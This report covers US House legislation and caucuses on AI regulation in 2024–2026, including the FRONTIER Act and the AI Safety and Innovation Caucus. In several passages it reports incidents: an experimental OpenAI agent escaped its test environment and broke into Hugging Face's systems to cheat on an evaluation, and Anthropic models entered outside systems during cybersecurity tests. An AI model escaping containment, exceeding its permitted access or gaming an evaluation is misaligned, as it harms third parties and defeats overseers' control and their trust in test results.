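In March 2026 Beyer introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, *H.R. 8031* (2026), to repeal the order. Matsui, a cosponsor, objected that the order used federal broadband money to threaten states that enforced their AI laws. All the House sponsors named in the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation* are Democrats. The bill had not moved beyond its first referral to two committees by early June, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8031*.

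Beyer and Obernolte both want federal AI rules, and much of their disagreement is about timing. Beyer said states must keep the power to protect the public "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development". He wants working federal protections in place before states give up any of that power. Obernolte fears that waiting will make a national law impossible.

McCaul has no known public position on preemption. He voted for the May 2025 budget bill, as did nearly every House Republican, but the bill was mainly about taxes and spending, so his vote is weak evidence of his views on AI.

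### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's 2026 proposals partly address Beyer's objection, because they would replace the state laws they override with federal rules. He had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that included preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 4 June the two released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, to collect comments before formally introducing it. Two more members from each party joined them, but none of the other AI Caucus co-chairs did.

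Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people and companies use them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would cover how a developer protects its models from theft and what it does if a model gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

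In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that people's safety should not depend on their zip code, because the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50". They also thought that only a bipartisan bill would survive changes of government. Under the draft, independent auditors would check whether a company's safety practices worked, and state attorneys general could help enforce the national rules. The draft would also require better federal data on AI and jobs, and more openness when AI was a major cause of mass layoffs.

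Critics replied that Congress could set a national minimum without barring states from going further. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states have often acted on technology when Congress stalled, and that AI changes too fast to give up that backstop. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

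Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. It would require the largest developers to document their models, manage their risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its requirements would vary with a developer's size. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said this scaling would target the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spare startups. Like the June draft, the bill aimed to set uniform national standards instead of leaving developers with differing state rules.

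Beyer, Matsui and McCaul have no known public positions on either proposal. Beyer's and Matsui's objections to Trump's order may not apply to these proposals, because the order included no federal protections in exchange. But a Democrat who accepts federal rules could still object to any ban on stricter state rules.

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

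On 16 September Trahan and Beyer led a letter asking House leaders for "an urgent Congressional response". Seven Democrats and three Republicans signed it, including Obernolte, so the letter brought together co-chairs from opposite sides of the preemption dispute. The signers called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said the House could immediately take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Trahan's release also promoted the FRONTIER Act, but signing the letter did not commit Beyer to the bill. Matsui and McCaul did not sign, which reveals little about their views because members skip such letters for many reasons.

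The signers sent the letter to the people who decide which bills get a vote. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December.

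## How it relates to the 2024 task force and the 2026 safety caucus

House members who specialize in AI often belong to several groups at once. Don Beyer has belonged to at least five: the AI Caucus, an informal working group under Speaker Kevin McCarthy, a Democrats-only working group, the House AI Task Force and the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The AI Caucus shares many members with the task force and the safety caucus, but the three differ in who set them up and what they have to produce.

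| | AI Caucus | House AI Task Force | AI Safety and Innovation Caucus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | John Delaney, in 2015 | Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, in February 2024 | George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer, in November 2026 |
| Who chooses the members | Members choose to join | Johnson and Jeffries appointed 12 each | Members choose to join |
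| What it must produce | Nothing | A report | Nothing, though its founders gave it five tasks |
| When it ends | Registration lapses with each Congress, but the caucus can renew it | It completed its report in December 2024 | Any registration lapses in January 2027, but the caucus can renew it |

The Speaker has great influence over which bills reach the House floor, so a group that the Speaker appoints reports to someone who can act on its advice. But the group also depends on that Speaker. McCarthy's working group stalled when he lost the speakership, while the AI Caucus carried on with the same officers.

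### From McCarthy's working group to the task force

In April 2023 McCarthy, a California Republican, started holding AI briefings for members of both parties. Two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, spoke that month, and McCarthy told Fox News (2023) that members could learn more "before we're doing any legislation". More than a year earlier he had taken a group of members to MIT, and he had asked the university to develop a course for the Intelligence Committee and others. His approach was close to the AI Caucus's motto, "Educate then Legislate", but he organized the sessions himself.

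McCarthy also formed an informal working group on legislation. Beyer, then a vice chair of the AI Caucus, said in Federal News Network's *New Congressional task force looks to make sure it's not left behind* that the caucus had been meeting monthly to talk about AI, "but no legislation was really moving". Nobody was sure which committees had jurisdiction or which bills had real support. Beyer said in early 2024 that McCarthy had set up the group "to try to actually bring bills to the floor", MeriTalk reported. The group's members included Beyer and Marcus Molinaro, a New York Republican.

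The House removed McCarthy as Speaker on 3 October 2023. Two weeks later, in MeriTalk's *House Tussles Slowing Down AI Work, AI Caucus Leader Says*, Beyer said the fight over a successor had made everything "slow down to stop", including AI bills. He and Molinaro expected the next Speaker, Mike Johnson of Louisiana, to revive the working group and get bills moving again.

On 20 February 2024, Johnson and Jeffries announced a 24-member task force to write a "comprehensive report" with principles, recommendations and policy proposals, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). They told it to consult the committees of jurisdiction and announced no deadline. The task force would not write legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. Its job was therefore more modest than that of McCarthy's group, which had aimed to pass bills. Beyer got a seat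 on the task force, but Molinaro did not.

### What the task force did and concluded

Jay Obernolte chaired the task force, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and self-described "recovering Computer Science major", as co-chair. It first met in Johnson's office. Obernolte planned some private sessions, where members would not have to worry about showing "a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". Others would follow the usual hearing format, with witnesses and formal questions, he said in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*.

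Over ten months the task force held 25 hearings and roundtables with people from industry, civil society and government, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*. That is more than twice the monthly pace Beyer described for the AI Caucus. Committees usually run their meetings by seniority and party, but Obernolte did not. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat from New York, said this made for "a pretty collaborative environment".

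The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. The report has 15 chapters, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations by its own count, as quoted in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* gives 85 recommendations.

One of the task force's main conclusions was that the government should regulate AI sector by sector (DLA Piper, *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework*, 2024). Agencies that already oversee medicine or banking, for example, would handle AI in those fields. The task force also advised Congress to check whether an AI problem was new before legislating, and to proceed in small steps. It found little evidence at the time for restricting open models, which anyone can download. It described a federal override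 of state laws as one possible tool and recommended studying existing rules across sectors.

The chapters covered subjects such as privacy, national security, health care and farming, but none was about people losing control of AI systems. Obernolte's thinking seems to have changed since then. His FRONTIER Act of 2026 would regulate the developers of the largest models directly, whatever sector their customers work in.

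Obernolte called the report a "roadmap for Congress". Lieu was more cautious, calling it "only the first step" and adding that "we don't know what we don't know", according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries.

Congress has acted on little of the task force's report. In May 2025 the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws, which the task force had not recommended. The same month, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The task force had discussed such fakes, but little of the credit for the law belongs to its report, because senators had introduced the bill six months before the report came out. The CREATE AI Act, on shared research computing, is still not law.

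In 2024 Beyer recalled a time when it was unclear which committees should handle AI bills. In September 2026 he and Lori Trahan organized a letter in which ten members, six of whom had served on the task force, told House leaders that committees had already sent "dozens of bipartisan bills" to the full House, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The signers wanted the leaders to schedule votes.

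### Whether the AI Caucus prepared the ground

Anna Eshoo, Beyer and Obernolte, three of the AI Caucus's four officers in 2024, served on the task force. The fourth, Michael McCaul, did not. Lieu and many other task force members also belonged to the caucus, according to DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024). This overlap is weak evidence that the caucus led to the task force, because party leaders looking for members who knew about AI would probably have picked many of the same people anyway.

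Beyer's account is more direct evidence, but it gives the caucus a small role. He said McCarthy stepped in because the caucus's monthly meetings were not producing legislation. McCarthy also had his own source of expertise, the MIT professors. Johnson and Jeffries said they chose members for their expertise and committee seats, and neither mentioned the caucus in his statements when the task force began or finished.

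The caucus may have helped the task force in less visible ways. Some task force members had already spent years discussing AI with colleagues from the other party, and they may have used what they learned at caucus briefings. But none of them is known to have attributed a recommendation to the caucus.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer on 19 November 2026. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes it as the first caucus in Congress to focus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI.

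The founders pointed to incidents from that summer. In July, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation, though no person had told it to. Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models got into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and had disclosed a fourth by 9 September.

The safety caucus's founders were also worried about people misusing AI. They wrote in a one-page summary that AI tools had "drastically reduced the technical skills required" for cyberattacks (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). In 2017, Delaney and Pete Olson had mentioned only job losses.

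The founders gave the new caucus five tasks:

- **Legislation:** develop proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills on the most serious AI risks.
- **Incidents:** bring in AI developers, technical experts and officials to brief Congress when something goes wrong, and look for policy responses.
- **Help for offices:** keep members and aides informed and connect them with outside experts.
- **Publicity:** raise public awareness through statements, articles and press events.
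- **The wider agenda:** help shape federal AI safety policy, and give members who are not on the relevant committees a way to contribute.

The release names 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs, 19 of them Democrats and seven Republicans. Smalley's figure of seven Republicans among 26 members therefore leaves out the co-chairs. With the co-chairs included, the caucus started with 29 members, eight of them Republicans. The AI Caucus had 32 members almost six years after its relaunch.

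Obernolte and Doris Matsui joined, so three of the AI Caucus's four co-chairs belong to the safety caucus. McCaul is not on the launch list, but he is leaving the House in January, so his absence may be unrelated to his views on safety. Eight of the safety caucus's 29 members had served on the 2024 task force, including Beyer, Lieu and Obernolte. Only two of those eight, Obernolte and Ben Cline of Virginia, are Republicans.

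Some members of the caucus also have influence elsewhere in the House. Lieu is vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, and Blake Moore of Utah is vice chair of the House Republican Conference. Zoe Lofgren and Jim Himes are the senior Democrats on the Science and Intelligence committees. They can argue for the AI caucus's positions in meetings where it has no formal role.

### Beyer's contrast between the two caucuses

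Beyer, who co-chairs both caucuses, calls the AI Caucus "educational" and wants the new safety caucus to work on policy. He hopes the new caucus will help get an AI safety bill to the president in the first half of 2027. In early 2024, he similarly told an audience that the AI Caucus's main purpose was to teach members and their aides about AI.

The new caucus plans to brief members and connect them with experts, as the AI Caucus has done since 2017. The bigger difference is its plan to endorse bills as a group. AI Caucus officers have sponsored many bills as individuals, but the caucus itself is not known to have endorsed any.

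One argument for keeping briefings separate from advocacy is that a member who is skeptical of regulation can attend an AI Caucus briefing without seeming to support a bill. If the AI Caucus started endorsing bills, it might lose some of the members who most need to hear from experts. The safety caucus can take positions, but it will probably attract members who are already worried about AI.

### Divisions among its members

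Members of the new caucus have already disagreed in public about the main AI bills. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of Democrats led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, rejected it the same day. The commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Lieu agreed with Trahan that the matter was urgent, but said legislation needed a real consensus.

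All five of these members joined the safety caucus five months later. So did Matsui, Lieu, Sara Jacobs and April McClain Delaney, the Democrats who had introduced the GUARDRAILS Act with Beyer to repeal Trump's order on state AI laws. The caucus includes several leading House figures on both sides of the dispute. Its founders did not mention state laws in their release, which probably made it easier for both sides to join. The question will be harder to avoid when they have to decide which bills to endorse.

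Party-only groups could divide members along party lines. Lieu said in June that his commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year for Jeffries to use if Democrats won the House. In 2023, the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, formed an AI working group that Beyer and Jacobs helped lead. Akin Gump's *House New Democrat Coalition Convenes AI Working Group* (2023) quotes the coalition's aim of developing "sensible, bipartisan policies". A party group can agree on a plan faster because it does not need to persuade the other party. But if Democrats arrive in 2027 with a finished plan, the Republicans in the safety caucus may have little reason to adopt it.

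Those Republicans are in a difficult position, because Trump's White House has opposed regulating AI. Moran said the country did not have to choose between innovation and safety, and Whitesides called the choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether" a false one. Almost any member could agree with both statements, but it is harder to agree on who should audit a model or what a company should have to do after an incident. In September, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers were finding little agreement on how to respond to AI's risks.

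Public opinion may encourage them to work together. The founders cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43 percent trusted neither party to manage it. A member of either party could reasonably see a political opportunity in those results.

### Whether the new caucus can do more

Like the AI Caucus, the 2026 safety caucus has none of a committee's powers, which matters most for its plan to respond to incidents. It can invite a company to explain how its model escaped a test, but the company can decline or send someone who reveals very little. Companies have been willing to brief the AI Caucus on their products, but they may be less willing to discuss their failures with lawmakers who want new rules.

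The Problem Solvers Caucus, a bipartisan House group known for seeking compromises, is evidence that a caucus can do more than hold briefings. It publishes a list of bills it has endorsed and has a working group on AI. On 24 September 2026, its co-chairs and the working group wrote to Trump as he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. They asked for closer cooperation with China on AI testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026).

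That caucus has advantages, however. Its website has a page for its own staff, whom an ordinary caucus may not employ. It also takes a formal position when three quarters of its members agree, including a majority from each party. Whitesides, Moran and Beyer did not include a rule for endorsements in their launch release. Without such a rule, a few members could block an endorsement, or the co-chairs could issue one that many members do not support.

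Even a strong endorsement would not guarantee a vote. Obernolte had chaired the Speaker's task force, but when he and Trahan released their draft in June, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation instead. The safety caucus began with about 7 percent of the House, but it could still help by finding more cosponsors and showing leaders that a bill would pass.

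Beyer's timetable is tight. Every pending bill expires when the current Congress ends in January, so members will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act or write something new. The AI in Government Act took 19 months to become law. The research resource task force act took almost seven, but only because Congress added it to the annual defense act, which usually passes in December. A bill that has to reach the president by June 2027 would probably have to pass on its own or as part of another bill that passes earlier in the year.
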